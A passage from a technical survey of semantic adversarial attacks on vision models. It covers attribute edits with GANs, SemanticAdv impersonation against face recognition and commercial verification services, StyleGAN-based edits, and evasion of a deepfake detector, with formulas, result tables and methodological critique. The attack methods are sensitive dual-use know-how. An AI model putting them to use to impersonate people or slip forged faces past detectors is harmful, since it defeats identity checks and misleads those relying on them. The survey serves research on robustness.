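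Under that limit, the Carlini-Wagner attack lowered accuracy to 0%. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps, lowered it to 26.2%, and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single large step, lowered it to 91.6%. An attack that rotates and shifts the image lowered it to 41.0%, though the limit did not apply to that attack. The best single-attribute edit lowered accuracy to 14.0%, and the best multi-attribute edit lowered it to 1.0%. Joshi and colleagues conclude that their attack is comparable to the best pixel attack and stronger than PGD and FGSM.

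The ranking is weak evidence of which attack is better. With a limit of 1.74, a mid-grey pixel can become anything from black to white, so an attacker could nearly replace the photograph with one of a different person. A pixel attack that still fails on a quarter of the photographs with that much freedom was probably badly tuned. FGSM changes every pixel by the full limit, which would wreck the picture. A limit this large also doesn't guarantee that the true label stays the same, so some of the classifier's answers counted as errors in the Carlini-Wagner result could be correct.

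### How the number of controls matters

Joshi and colleagues expected an attack to become stronger as the number of controls, $k$, increased. They tested this on artificial data, where they could vary $k$ freely. They shrank ten MNIST digits, one of each kind, to 10 by 10 pixels and made 500 samples by adding random noise to them. A two-layer network learned to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with 99.6% accuracy. They then attacked it with two simple stand-ins for a generator:

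$$\tilde x=x+U\delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde x=U\,\mathrm{diag}(\delta)\,U^\top x$$

The $k$ columns of $U$ are fixed patterns of 100 pixel values, and $\delta$ holds one control for each. The additive version on the left adds a chosen amount of each pattern to the image. The multiplicative version on the right measures how much of each pattern the image contains, rescales those amounts and discards the rest of the image. This is similar to a small encoder-decoder.

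Accuracy fell for both versions as $k$ rose towards 50. The additive attack was stronger at every $k$, and setting negative pixel values to zero afterwards, a simple nonlinearity, weakened both. Joshi and colleagues were surprised that more nonlinear edits made weaker attacks, and they left the explanation to later work. With fewer than 100 patterns, the multiplicative version generally can't reproduce the original image at any setting, so some of its successes may come from the discarded detail.

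They also proved a bound for an even simpler case. Two classes form round clouds of points with spread $\sigma$, centred on $\theta$ and $-\theta$. A linear classifier with weights $w$, a vector of length 1, answers according to the sign of $\langle w,x\rangle$. The attacker may add any combination of the $k$ patterns that changes no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. Let $\beta$ be the probability that some allowed edit makes the classifier wrong about a random point. Theorem 1 gives

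$$\beta\le\exp\left(-\frac{\big(\langle w,\theta\rangle-k\,\|U\|_{\infty,1}\,\|w^\top U\|_\infty\,\varepsilon\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

as long as the difference in the inner brackets is not negative. The term $\langle w,\theta\rangle$ is the distance from the centre of a class to the decision boundary. The product after it limits how far an edit can push a point towards the boundary. Within that product, $\|w^\top U\|_\infty$ is the largest overlap between the classifier's weights and any one pattern, and $\|U\|_{\infty,1}$ converts the limit on pixels into a limit on controls.

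Suppose that $\sigma$ is 1, the centre lies 4 from the boundary, and each control adds 0.1 to the possible push. With 10 controls the error is at most 1.1%. With 20 it is at most 13.5%, and with 30 at most 60.7%. In the corresponding result for pixel attacks, by Schmidt and colleagues, the push grows with $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. Joshi and colleagues therefore read their theorem as showing that the number of controls takes the place of the number of pixels. (The supplement states the theorem with $\sqrt k$, but its proof arrives at $k$.)

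The bound can still depend on the number of pixels through $\|U\|_{\infty,1}$. For a single control whose pattern has the same strength at every pixel, $\|U\|_{\infty,1}$ equals $\sqrt d$, which is about 443 for a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels. If the classifier's weights align with that pattern, the bound for this one control is no better than the bound for a pixel attack. The factor $k$ isn't strictly needed, because an earlier line of the proof limits the sum of the sizes of all the controls to $\|U\|_{\infty,1}\,\varepsilon$, which gives a tighter bound without $k$. How far the attacker can shift the classifier's output depends on how well the controls align with the classifier's weights, as well as on how many controls there are.

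Joshi and colleagues call the analysis stylized and not directly applicable to deep networks. It leaves out the curved decision boundaries of a deep classifier and the nonlinear edits of a real generator. It also assumes a small limit on pixel changes, which the attribute attack doesn't have. Finally, it counts every changed prediction as an error, even when the point has moved into the middle of the other class.

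*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) finds empirically that when an attack on a real network can use only $k$ of the $d$ dimensions of an image, its success depends on $\varepsilon\,(k/d)^{1/q}$. For an L∞ limit, $q$ is 1, so an attacker with a third of the dimensions needs three times the perturbation. If this rule applied to three attribute controls and 196,608 pixel values, the attack would need a perturbation 65,536 times as large as a full pixel attack needs, which is more than the range of pixel values allows. Yet the three-control Fader networks fooled the gender classifier on at least 97% of the photographs. Attribute controls therefore don't behave like a few arbitrary directions. They change features that a gender classifier relies on, and people may rely on some of the same features.

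### Whether the label survived

Both AttGAN attacks on the gender classifier included a moustache. People may well take a woman's face with an added moustache for a man's, in which case "male" is the correct classification. Song and colleagues had crowd workers label the faces in their gender attack a year earlier, but Joshi and colleagues had nobody label theirs. Every figure in the table therefore mixes errors with an unknown number of correct classifications.

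Examples from He and colleagues suggest how easily such an edit changes a person's apparent gender. In two older editors, adding a moustache made women look like men. In a third, making the hair blond made all three men in their comparison look like women, because most of the blond people in its training photographs were women. In their examples, AttGAN kept the women recognisable as women, even though its training photographs included few or no women with moustaches.

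Those were ordinary edits, whereas in the attack the optimizer searches for any change that makes the classifier output "male". The loss falls just as much when the face starts to look like a man's, so any remaining link between a control and gender helps the attack. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that attributes are hard to separate fully.

Age raises a similar doubt if aging a face with the editor also makes it look less feminine. Eyeglasses raise the least doubt, since they don't change a person's apparent gender. They gave the weakest of the three single-attribute attacks, but the classifier was still wrong about 48% of the photographs. Changes in apparent gender may not explain why the other two attributes did better, since nose shape also beat eyeglasses against the age classifier. Perhaps the nose-shape network alters more of the face.

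The edited faces may also look unrealistic. In the ratings that Lample and colleagues collected, workers judged fewer than half of the faces with glasses added or removed to be real photographs, even though those edits stayed within the range the network had trained on, which the attack could greatly exceed. Joshi and colleagues show some edited faces that the classifier still labelled correctly despite severe artefacts, and they ask whether requiring images to look natural might itself be a strong defence.

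### Day and night in driving scenes

The supplement extends the attack to Berkeley Deep Drive, a dataset of road scenes photographed from cars. AttGAN controls only the time of day here, and the target model chooses between more than two classes. In the examples from Joshi and colleagues, adjusting this control makes the classifier mistake cars for traffic signs or trucks, trucks for cars or signs, and signs for cars. They give no success rate, so the examples don't show how often the attack works.

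In *Attribute-Controlled Traffic Data Augmentation Using Conditional Generative Models*, Mukherjee, Joshi and colleagues (2019) trained an editor of this kind on cars and traffic signs cut out of the scenes, with a 30-pixel margin on every side to keep the surrounding light visible. Since dusk is gradual, they also trained the network on values between day and night. It learned to dim a car's tail lights as night turned into day, and it worked on whole scenes although it had trained only on the cut-outs.

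The original label is more likely to stay correct here than in the gender attack, because people would still recognise a car in a scene changed to night unless the edit made it too dark or distorted.

All the measured results, however, come from binary classifiers, where the attacker only has to push a face across one boundary. Impersonating a chosen person is much harder. When Qiu and colleagues optimized attribute values this way against face recognition networks, at most 0.31% of their attempts succeeded.

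## Interpolating StarGAN feature maps against face recognition (2019–2020)

Adjusting attribute values gave attackers too little control for impersonation, so Qiu and colleagues optimized feature maps inside the generator, a retrained StarGAN. Their attack, SemanticAdv, encodes a face with and without an edit such as paler skin, then optimizes how to combine the two encodings.

### One generator for many attributes

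Earlier GANs for editing photographs each learned one change, such as from black hair to blond. Converting between any two of $k$ looks therefore took $k(k-1)$ generators, or twelve for four looks. *StarGAN* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) uses one generator for all the changes. The generator receives the photograph with the wanted attributes added as extra image channels, so every pixel comes with the same list of attribute values.

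For a photograph $x$ with attributes $a$ and a randomly chosen new set $b$, the generator minimises

$$L_{\text{StarGAN}}=L_{\text{real}}\big(G(x,b)\big)+L_{\text{cls}}\big(G(x,b),b\big)+10\,\|x-G(G(x,b),a)\|_1$$

The first two terms are the same as in AttGAN, but the reconstruction term differs. AttGAN rebuilds the photograph with its attributes unchanged, whereas StarGAN edits the face, reverses the edit and compares the result with the original. The original would be hard to recover if the first edit had replaced the face with someone else's, so the term favors edits that keep the person's features. It checks this only indirectly, because the edited image could also carry the information needed for recovery in details too faint for people to notice.

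Choi and colleagues asked crowd workers to pick the best of four edited faces, each produced by a different model. StarGAN won 66.2% of the votes for hair colour and 70.6% for age, but only 39.1% for gender, where the runner-up got 31.4%. Workers judged realism, the quality of the edit and the preservation of identity in a single vote, so the votes don't separately measure how well StarGAN preserves identity.

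StarGAN seemed to preserve a person's identity better than one of its rivals, and Choi and colleagues suspected this was because it does not compress the face into a short list of numbers. Two layers shrink the image to a quarter of its width and height, six blocks of layers process it, and two more layers enlarge it. In between, the face is a feature map, a grid with a list of numbers at each position. The numbers in the top left corner of the grid still describe the top left corner of the photograph.

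### Two ways to mix an edit with the original

The attacker starts from a photograph $x$ with attributes $a$ and switches one attribute on or off, which gives $b$. The simpler way to search between the original and the edit is to mix the attribute values:

$$x^*=G\big(x,\;\alpha a+(1-\alpha)b\big),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

If the edit adds eyeglasses, $\alpha=0.3$ sets the eyeglasses control to 0.7. Since $a$ and $b$ differ in only one attribute, the search varies a single number.

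SemanticAdv mixes feature maps instead. It splits the generator at a chosen layer into an encoder, $\mathrm{Enc}$, and a decoder, $\mathrm{Dec}$:

$$f^*=\beta\odot\mathrm{Enc}(x,a)+(1-\beta)\odot\mathrm{Enc}(x,b),\qquad x^*=\mathrm{Dec}(f^*)$$

The tensor $\beta$ holds a separate weight between 0 and 1 for every number in the feature map, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If an entry is 0.2 for the original face and 0.8 for the edited one, a weight of 0.25 on the original gives 0.65. Changing all the weights together produces a gradual transition between the original and the edit, but letting them differ can produce images that no setting of the attribute control would give.

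The attack adjusts $\beta$ by gradient descent to minimise

$$L=\max\big\{\kappa,\;d(x^*,x_{\text{target}})\big\}+\lambda L_{\text{smooth}}(\beta)$$

The left-hand term is the impersonation loss described earlier, with $\kappa$ as the match threshold. In *verification_attack.py*, the attack script that Qiu and colleagues released, $d$ is the squared distance between embeddings scaled to length 1. This equals $2-2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. The attacker must therefore bring the two embeddings within about 68° of each other for a threshold of 1.244, and within about 45° for a threshold of 0.597.

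The smoothness penalty compares neighbouring positions in the grid:

$$L_{\text{smooth}}(\beta)=\sum_{h,w}\|\beta_{h+1,w}-\beta_{h,w}\|_2^2+\sum_{h,w}\|\beta_{h,w+1}-\beta_{h,w}\|_2^2$$

Here $\beta_{h,w}$ is the list of weights at row $h$ and column $w$. The penalty favours patches of similar weights over speckle, which tends to keep the image free of visible noise. But no term in the loss compares the image with the source photograph, so the only limit on how far the face can change is that every feature must stay between its original and edited values.

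StarGAN also doesn't reproduce a photograph exactly, even with the attributes unchanged. Before the attack, Qiu and colleagues therefore look for a slightly altered input whose reconstruction matches the photograph better:

$$x'=\arg\min_{u}\|G(u,a)-x\|$$

They then encode $x'$ in place of $x$. The script finds $x'$ in 300 steps and penalises distance from $x$. This correction makes the result more faithful, and Qiu and colleagues checked that the correction alone wasn't fooling the networks. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, $x'$ matched the target for at most 0.08% of faces, and its reconstruction for at most 0.23%.

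### One number against 401,408

Qiu and colleagues sampled 1,280 people from CelebA, cropped their photographs to 112 by 112 pixels, and paired each person with one other person to impersonate. They edited each face in 17 ways, changing hair (blond, wavy, bangs, receding hairline), make-up and accessories (heavy make-up, lipstick, eyeglasses, earrings), skin (pale, rosy cheeks, bags under the eyes), eyebrows (bushy, arched), expression (smiling, mouth slightly open), age and chubbiness. They called all 17 edits identity-preserving, although making someone older or chubbier changes the face much more than lipstick does.

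The attacks targeted four face recognition networks. Each had 50 or 101 layers and was trained with either softmax loss, the usual loss for classifiers, or cosine loss, which works on the angles between embeddings. The table gives the success of each kind of mixing against the 101-layer network trained with softmax loss.

| What the attack mixes | Numbers to vary | Success at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 | Success at 1 in 10,000 |
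|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute value | 1 | 0.08% | 0.00% |
| First feature map after shrinking | 401,408 | 99.38% | 59.53% |
| Second feature map after shrinking | 401,408 | 100.00% | 98.44% |
| Last feature map before enlarging | 401,408 | 100.00% | 99.45% |
| Feature map after one enlargement | 802,816 | 100.00% | 97.58% |
| Feature map after two enlargements | 1,605,632 | 99.69% | 73.52% |

Qiu and colleagues used the last map before enlarging for the rest of their experiments. (Another of their tables gives its success at the stricter rate as 100%.)

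A success rate of 0.08% is one face out of 1,280. Mixing attribute values worked on two faces for each of the 50-layer networks and on four for the 101-layer cosine network. The plain edits, which switch the attribute fully and optimize nothing, had the same success rates, so optimizing $\alpha$ seems not to have helped. These rates are also close to chance, since about one pair of strangers in 1,000 matches at this threshold.

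Joshi and colleagues could fool a gender classifier by changing only attribute values, because the classifier has a single boundary to cross and attributes linked to gender can push a face towards it. To impersonate someone, an attacker must bring a face's embedding, a list of 256 numbers, close to that person's embedding. Changing a single attribute value moves the embedding along a curve that is unlikely to pass near the target. The curve is also likely to be short, because recognition networks learn to give the same person nearly the same embedding with and without glasses.

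Joshi and colleagues also used up to six controls at once and let the Fader controls go far beyond their training values, while Qiu and colleagues varied only one control, between absent and present. The 0.08% result therefore shows that one bounded control isn't enough. A joint search over all 17 controls would have been a fairer test of attribute values.

The number of weights in $\beta$ depends on the size of the generator. The published StarGAN turns a photograph of 112 by 112 pixels into a grid of 28 by 28 positions with 256 numbers at each, or 200,704 in all. Qiu and colleagues doubled the width of the network, so their grid has 512 numbers at each position and $\beta$ has 401,408 weights. That is nearly 11 times the 37,632 values that a pixel attack can change in the same photograph. Even if $\beta$ were perfectly smooth, with the same list of weights at every position, 512 weights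 could still vary independently, because the smoothness penalty doesn't link the weights within a list.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that the feature map works better because it offers more freedom. The table supports this only in part. The first and last maps before enlarging contain the same number of values, yet their results differ by 40 percentage points at the stricter threshold, and the largest map does worse than one a quarter of its size. Mixing near the output may be closer to blending two finished pictures, because few layers remain to turn the mixture into something new.

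### How far this is still an edit of one attribute

The chosen attribute limits which features can change. If adding glasses leaves a feature unchanged, both encodings have the same value there, so its interpolation weight has no effect. In Qiu and colleagues' examples, the changes are concentrated around the edited part of the face, whereas the Carlini-Wagner pixel attack spreads its changes over the whole picture.

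Within those limits, the optimizer can choose any combination, and this freedom, rather than the attribute, seems to cause the errors. Without optimization, at most four of 1,280 faces matched their target under any of the 17 edits. After optimization, the average edit succeeded 99.3% of the time against the 101-layer softmax network at the looser threshold, and all 17 edits succeeded on 94.0% of faces. Lipstick, a receding hairline and a smile can't all make one person resemble the same stranger. The successful images instead share a pattern that the optimizer added, which doesn't correspond to any named attribute.

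SemanticAdv is better understood as a perturbation that has to fit inside an attribute edit than as the edit itself. It would be fair to describe one of its images as the same woman with paler skin, but that would leave out the part of the change that fools the network. The loss doesn't require the new attribute to appear in full, since the interpolation weights can stay close to the original face wherever that helps. This makes SemanticAdv much stronger than a search over attribute values, but less useful for finding out which attributes confuse a network.

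It is also unclear whether the faces still looked like the source person, because the loss pulls their embeddings towards another person's and the human study did not test identity.

### Which attributes worked best

At the looser threshold, edits to almost every attribute succeeded nearly every time, so differences between attributes appear only at the stricter one. There, edits to arched eyebrows and to a slightly open mouth succeeded less than half the time, while success rates for pale skin and eyeglasses fell relatively little. Qiu and colleagues conclude that recognition networks withstand changes to local shapes better than changes to colour or to the whole face.

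The mixing method suggests another explanation. Paler skin alters features all over the face, so a large share of the weights in $\beta$ can affect the image, whereas arching the eyebrows alters a small area, so most of the weights have little effect.

An experiment on landmark detection supports this second explanation. The target network places 68 points on a face to mark the eyes, nose, mouth and outline. Qiu and colleagues tried to make it report eyes rotated by 90°. The average distance between its points and the intended false ones started at 28.0% of the size of the face. Editing eyeglasses reduced this distance to 8.6% and pale skin to 10.7%, but arched eyebrows only to 23.4%. When the aim was to push the points out of a central box, eyeglasses and pale skin again worked best of the eight attributes tested, and arched eyebrows worst. Since a network with a different task produced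 much the same ranking, the ranking probably depends more on how much of the image each edit changes than on what recognition networks have learned.

Later attacks rely on a more deliberate choice of attributes. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes* (2023) criticizes changing one attribute without regard to the face and predicts which attributes matter most for each image. *Adv-Attribute* (2022) spreads its changes over several attributes, and *SemDiff* (2025) jointly optimizes the weights of several attributes in a diffusion model.

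### Seventeen tries against one

In SemanticAdv's headline success rates, a face counts as a success if any of its 17 edits works. The Carlini-Wagner pixel attack produced only one image per face and also reached 100% on all four networks at every threshold tested. SemanticAdv was therefore no stronger than this pixel attack when the attacker had the target network's gradients. Per image, it was weaker at the strict threshold, where its average edit succeeded between 76.6% and 95.6% of the time, depending on the network.

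The 101-layer cosine network was more vulnerable than its softmax counterpart, averaging 91.1% against 76.6% at that threshold, although their ordinary accuracy was almost the same. Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference in vulnerability to the training loss. The match thresholds may have contributed, since the cosine network accepted distances up to 0.809 and the softmax network only up to 0.597.

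### Transfer to other networks

SemanticAdv had a clearer advantage in transfer attacks. Qiu and colleagues optimized images on the 101-layer softmax network and tested the successful ones on the other three networks. They also tested a combined attack, which makes an ordinary StarGAN edit and then runs the Carlini-Wagner attack on the edited photograph. For the results in the table, they optimized images until they reached the threshold for a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, and tested them on the other networks at the threshold for 1 in 1,000.

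| Network tested | Carlini-Wagner | StarGAN edit, then Carlini-Wagner | SemanticAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 layers, softmax | 53.0% | 61.5% | 86.2% |
| 50 layers, cosine | 57.9% | 57.0% | 83.7% |
| 101 layers, cosine | 61.7% | 69.5% | 88.8% |

When optimization stopped at the looser threshold, only 10.8% to 23.6% of the SemanticAdv images succeeded, compared with 3.2% to 8.0% for Carlini-Wagner. At most 4.8% of the images optimized on the cosine networks transferred to other networks at that threshold.

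SemanticAdv beat the combined attack by 19 to 27 percentage points. Both edit an attribute, so the edit alone can't explain the gap. Perhaps changes that pass through a decoder trained to generate faces affect features that all recognition networks use. But the Carlini-Wagner attack here also carried a penalty for altering pixels, which SemanticAdv did not. Larger changes often transfer better, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of their size from that of the decoder.

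All four networks were also trained on the same photographs, MS-Celeb-1M, so they probably shared more weaknesses than unrelated systems would. The Carlini-Wagner attack was an easy baseline to beat, because it looks for changes that only just succeed.

### Commercial face verification services

Qiu and colleagues then submitted images to three online services: Face++ from the Chinese company Megvii, AliYun from Alibaba, and Microsoft Azure. They had no access to the services' models and did not use the responses to improve their images. For SemanticAdv and the two Carlini-Wagner attacks, they optimized the images against the 101-layer softmax network until the distance fell to 0.30, an angle of about 32°.

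The test also included two pixel attacks designed for transfer, each limited to changing a pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. MI-FGSM accumulates gradients over many steps to keep a steadier direction, and in this test it used several networks at once. M-DI²-FGSM also applies random transformations to the image during these steps. Azure published no thresholds for given false match rates, so an attack on it counted as successful if the service put the likelihood of a match above 0.5.

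| Images submitted | Face++, 1 in 1,000 | Face++, 1 in 10,000 | AliYun, 1 in 1,000 | AliYun, 1 in 10,000 | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Plain StarGAN edits | 4.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 37.2% | 20.4% | 18.0% | 9.5% | 3.1% |
| StarGAN edit, then Carlini-Wagner | 47.5% | 26.0% | 20.0% | 8.5% | 5.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 53.9% | 30.6% | 29.5% | 17.5% | 10.8% |
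| M-DI²-FGSM | 56.1% | 33.7% | 30.0% | 18.0% | 12.0% |
| SemanticAdv | 67.7% | 48.2% | 36.5% | 19.5% | 15.6% |

SemanticAdv came first in every column, but some of its leads were small. The percentages are consistent with a sample of about 200 faces per service. On AliYun, 36.5% against 30% would then be 73 faces against 60, and 19.5% against 18% would be 39 against 36. Gaps that small could easily be chance. The lead on Face++, roughly 132 faces against 110, is more convincing, but part of it would come from extra tries if a face again counted as a success when any of its 17 edits worked. The two transfer attacks were also held back by a limit of 8 on pixel changes, which SemanticAdv did not have.

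The success rate depended at least as much on how far the optimization ran as on the kind of attack. On Face++ at the looser threshold, SemanticAdv succeeded on 20.0% of faces when it stopped at a distance of 1.244, 58.3% at 0.597, and 67.7% at 0.30. Running the optimization further also makes the changes more visible.

These scores describe the services as they were around 2019 and 2020, and they don't show how the companies' later systems would respond.

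### Tests against defences

Some defences try to remove a perturbation before the image reaches the network. Qiu and colleagues tested JPEG compression, slight blurring, and reducing each colour value from 8 bits to 4. SemanticAdv images survived all three better than Carlini-Wagner images. This is plausible because the smoothness penalty favours broad changes over fine noise, and these defences mainly remove fine noise.

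They also tried AMI, which detects manipulated faces by building a second version of a recognition network that relies more on facial attributes. AMI flagged 8% of the SemanticAdv images and 12% of the Carlini-Wagner images when set to wrongly flag 10% of untouched photographs. It was therefore close to useless against both attacks, so little can be concluded about attribute edits in particular.

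To test adversarial training, Qiu and colleagues taught a 50-layer network to tell apart 10 people from CelebA, using photographs perturbed by up to 8 out of 255. The network correctly identified 86.7% of clean photographs, 46.7% of photographs under a pixel attack with the same limit, and 10% of the SemanticAdv images, which were not held to that limit. The percentages fit a test set of 30 photographs, so the difference between the two attacks amounts to about 11 pictures. Like the results of Song and colleagues with generated images, this suggests that training on small perturbations gives little protection against larger changes, but the test was too small to establish how much.

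### Street scenes

For street scenes, Qiu and colleagues replaced StarGAN with a generator that produces images from a label map, which gives every pixel a class such as road, car or pedestrian. The edit adds an object to the label map, such as a car next to a pedestrian. The attack encodes the scene with and without the added object and mixes the two feature maps as before. The target network assigns a class to every pixel of the resulting image. In one example, it no longer detects the pedestrian beside the inserted car. In another, it labels a cyclist as a pedestrian.

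The original label is more reliable here than in the face experiments, because the pedestrian is still plainly visible. The reported success rate of 83.8% (± 11.2) is harder to interpret, because it is the share of pixels that the network assigned to the attacker's chosen class, not the share of attempts in which a pedestrian disappeared. If the attacker wants most of the road, buildings and sky to keep their usual labels, those pixels count towards the score even when the attack on the pedestrian fails.

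## Editing real faces through StyleGAN inversion (2019–2026)

StarGAN can make only the edits it learned from labelled attributes, and Qiu and colleagues used it on photographs of 112 by 112 pixels. StyleGAN, which Tero Karras, Samuli Laine and Timo Aila introduced in 2018, generates faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and learns to separate coarse features from fine ones without labels. But it doesn't take a photograph as input, so an attacker who wants to edit a real face must first find a latent code from which StyleGAN can reproduce it. This step is called inversion, and any detail it loses makes the edit less faithful to the photograph.

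### How StyleGAN builds a face

Older GANs feed the random code $z$ directly into the network that generates the image. StyleGAN first passes $z$ through an eight-layer mapping network, which turns it into another list of 512 numbers, $w$. Because $w$ doesn't have to follow a fixed distribution as $z$ does, it can spread out in whatever way suits the training photographs, which makes it easier for different features to lie along different directions.

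A synthesis network then builds the image. It starts from a grid of 4 by 4 positions and doubles the resolution until it reaches 1,024, with two layers at each size, or 18 in all. After each layer, a learned linear function of $w$ supplies a scale $y_{s,i}$ and an offset $y_{b,i}$ for every feature map $h_i$:

$$h_i\;\leftarrow\;y_{s,i}\,\frac{h_i-\mu(h_i)}{\sigma(h_i)}+y_{b,i}$$

Subtracting the mean $\mu$ and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ removes the feature's original strength, so the new scale sets how strongly it appears. These scales and offsets are the style variables, $y$. Each layer also receives a grid of random noise, $\eta$, which controls where fine details such as freckles and single hairs appear.

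StyleGAN's first layers work on a coarse grid, so their styles control large features. *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) describes a model trained on bedrooms in which the first layers control the camera's viewpoint, the middle layers control the furniture, and the last layers control colours and materials. In faces, the first layers control the pose, face shape and general hairstyle, and the last layers affect make-up and colour.

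An attacker can search at several points in this network:

- In W, all 18 layers receive the same $w$, so there are 512 numbers to vary.
- In W+, each layer has its own list, which makes 9,216 numbers.
- In style space, the search adjusts the scales and offsets directly.
- In F, it adjusts feature maps inside the synthesis network, much as SemanticAdv does in StarGAN.

Adding a direction to the code edits an attribute: $x'=G(w+s\,u)$, where $u$ might be the direction for eyeglasses and $s$ sets the strength of the edit. A common way to find $u$ is to train a linear classifier to separate the codes of faces with and without glasses. However, directions for different attributes are often correlated.

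### Exact reconstruction or easy editing

Inversion by optimization searches for the code whose image best matches the photograph:

$$\hat w=\arg\min_w\;\|x-G(w)\|^2+\alpha\,\|\phi(x)-\phi(G(w))\|^2$$

The first term compares pixels, and the second compares features $\phi$ from a network that approximates human judgements of similarity. An encoder is much faster because it predicts the code in one pass, but it is usually less exact. The two methods also work well together. *Transferable Adversarial Facial Images for Privacy Protection* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) starts from an encoder's prediction and refines it for 1,200 steps.

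Searching a space with more free numbers reconstructs a face more accurately but makes it harder to edit. Li and colleagues describe W as the easiest space to edit but too restricted to reproduce many faces, F as the most exact and the hardest to edit, and W+ as a compromise. Editing gets harder because the synthesis network was trained only on codes from the mapping network, with the same $w$ at every layer. A search with 9,216 free numbers can find a combination that reproduces the photograph but lies far from any such code, and there the eyeglasses direction may no longer add a clean pair of glasses.

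A third approach keeps the encoder's code and adjusts the generator's weights until that code reproduces the photograph. CLIP2Protect, a 2023 method for protecting photographs from face recognition, does this in 450 steps per picture. In one example, the commercial service Face++ scored the encoder's reconstruction at 62.38 out of 100 for similarity to the original photograph, and at 98.96 after the adjustment. If a dodging attack started from the first reconstruction, part of the drop in similarity would come from reconstruction error rather than from the edit.

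A poor reconstruction helps impersonation much less, because it would resemble one particular stranger only by chance. In CLIP2Protect's tests, 5.7% of the reconstructions matched the person to be impersonated, compared with 4.6% of the original photographs.

### Changing styles and noise separately

Poursaeed and colleagues attack either the style variables or the noise. A step of the style attack is

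$$y\;\leftarrow\;y-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_y\,J\big(g(y,\eta),\,t\big)\Big)$$

where $g$ is the synthesis network and $J$ is the target model's loss for the answer $t$ that the attacker wants. The noise attack is the same with $\eta$ in place of $y$ and a larger step. When any wrong answer will do, they set $t$ to the class that the model considered least likely at the start, which worked better than simply raising the loss on the correct class.

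The search stops as soon as the model misclassifies the image. The style attack needed about seven steps of 0.004 on average, both against a gender classifier and in untargeted attacks on LSUN, a dataset of scene and object photographs, so in a typical run no style variable moved by more than about 0.03. The noise attack took an average of 3.7 steps on LSUN and 6.2 on faces. Both target models misclassified every attacked image in the test.

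Poursaeed and colleagues made these measurements on images that StyleGAN had generated from random codes. For each real photograph, they first optimized $y$ and $\eta$ until the output resembled it. They showed examples of the results but reported no success rate.

The gender examples leave doubt about whether the edits changed the true label, as do those of Joshi and colleagues. In some, the attack removed a man's beard, and in others it made a woman's face more masculine. Crowd workers checked labels for the LSUN images but not for the faces. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues later wrote in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021) that coarse style changes do not alter labels such as gender, which is hard to reconcile with their earlier description.

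The 2021 paper uses the attack mainly to produce training data. For each generated image, the program changes the styles or noise of a few neighbouring layers at a time. To exclude unrealistic pictures, it keeps only results that fool the classifier in fewer than 10 steps. The classifier then trains on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. The table compares its accuracy on LSUN with that of two classifiers trained on other attacks.

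| Training images | Ordinary images | Style and noise edits | PGD | Spatial distortion | Recolouring | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style and noise edits | 89.5% | 78.4% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% | 28.9% |
| PGD perturbations | 81.2% | 6.3% | 56.7% | 5.1% | 37.9% | 2.8% |
| Perceptual attack | 72.4% | 18.3% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 42.5% | 30.1% |

Training the classifier on the edits helped against distortion and recolouring that were absent from its training, while training on PGD perturbations helped little against distortion. Training on the perceptual attack, which limits changes by a learned measure of similarity instead of a pixel norm, protected nearly as well against unseen attacks, but accuracy on ordinary images was much lower.

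Adversarial training on the edited images raised the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images from 88.9% to 89.5%. It raised the gender classifier's accuracy from 95.7% to 96.2%. These gains are small, but Poursaeed and colleagues found that training on the images generated by Song and colleagues lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 1.4 points. If many edited faces had really changed gender, the classifier would have been trained on wrong labels, so the slight gain is weak evidence that most faces kept their labels.

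### Passing a forensic detector

In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) attacked a detector that distinguishes generated images from real photographs. The correct label is certain in this task because every face StyleGAN produces is generated, whatever it looks like, so the detector is wrong whenever it classifies one as real.

They looked for a single latent input, $\tilde w$, that would work for every face. Each step draws a random code $z$, generates the face $g(z,\tilde w)$, and adjusts $\tilde w$ to lower the detector's score for "fake". (The published update adds the gradient of this score, which would raise it, so the sign is probably a misprint.) The attacker can then use $\tilde w$ for any number of new faces without further optimization.

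$\tilde w$ is probably StyleGAN's noise inputs rather than a code in W, despite the letter. Carlini and Farid describe it as holding low-level attributes such as freckles, and $z$ as holding gender, pose and hair. In StyleGAN, $z$ affects the image only through $w$, so if $\tilde w$ were a code in W, fixing it would produce nearly the same face every time. Their examples show different people, each almost indistinguishable from the version without the attack.

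They measured the detector by its AUC, the probability that it gives a random generated image a higher fake score than a random real photograph. Guessing gives 0.5. On StyleGAN faces, the universal latent input lowered the AUC from 0.99 to 0.17. Their pixel attacks lowered it further, to 0.085 with a small visible patch that was also the same for every image. They did not test the latent input on a detector they had no access to. Their transfer attack on such a detector perturbed pixels and lowered the AUC to 0.22.

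A forger may not need these methods. Carlini and Farid point out that someone who wants a fake profile picture can use any convincing face, so getting one past a detector that catches 90% of them would take ten attempts on average.

### Noise on several attributes at once

*Adv-Attribute*, an attack by Jia and colleagues, returns to impersonation. It uses StyleGAN directions for five attributes (smiling, eyeglasses, moustache, blurriness and pale skin) and adds learned noise to each. If $m$ is the latent code of the source photograph, $u_i$ the direction for attribute $i$ and $n_i$ its noise, the edited face is

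$$\hat x=G\Big(m+\sum_{i=1}^{N}v_i\Big),\qquad v_i=u_i+n_i$$

A small network for each attribute produces the noise. Its input is the difference between the source and target faces' features in a middle layer of a face recognition network.

Two losses pull in different directions. With $e(x)$ for the embedding of a face, they are

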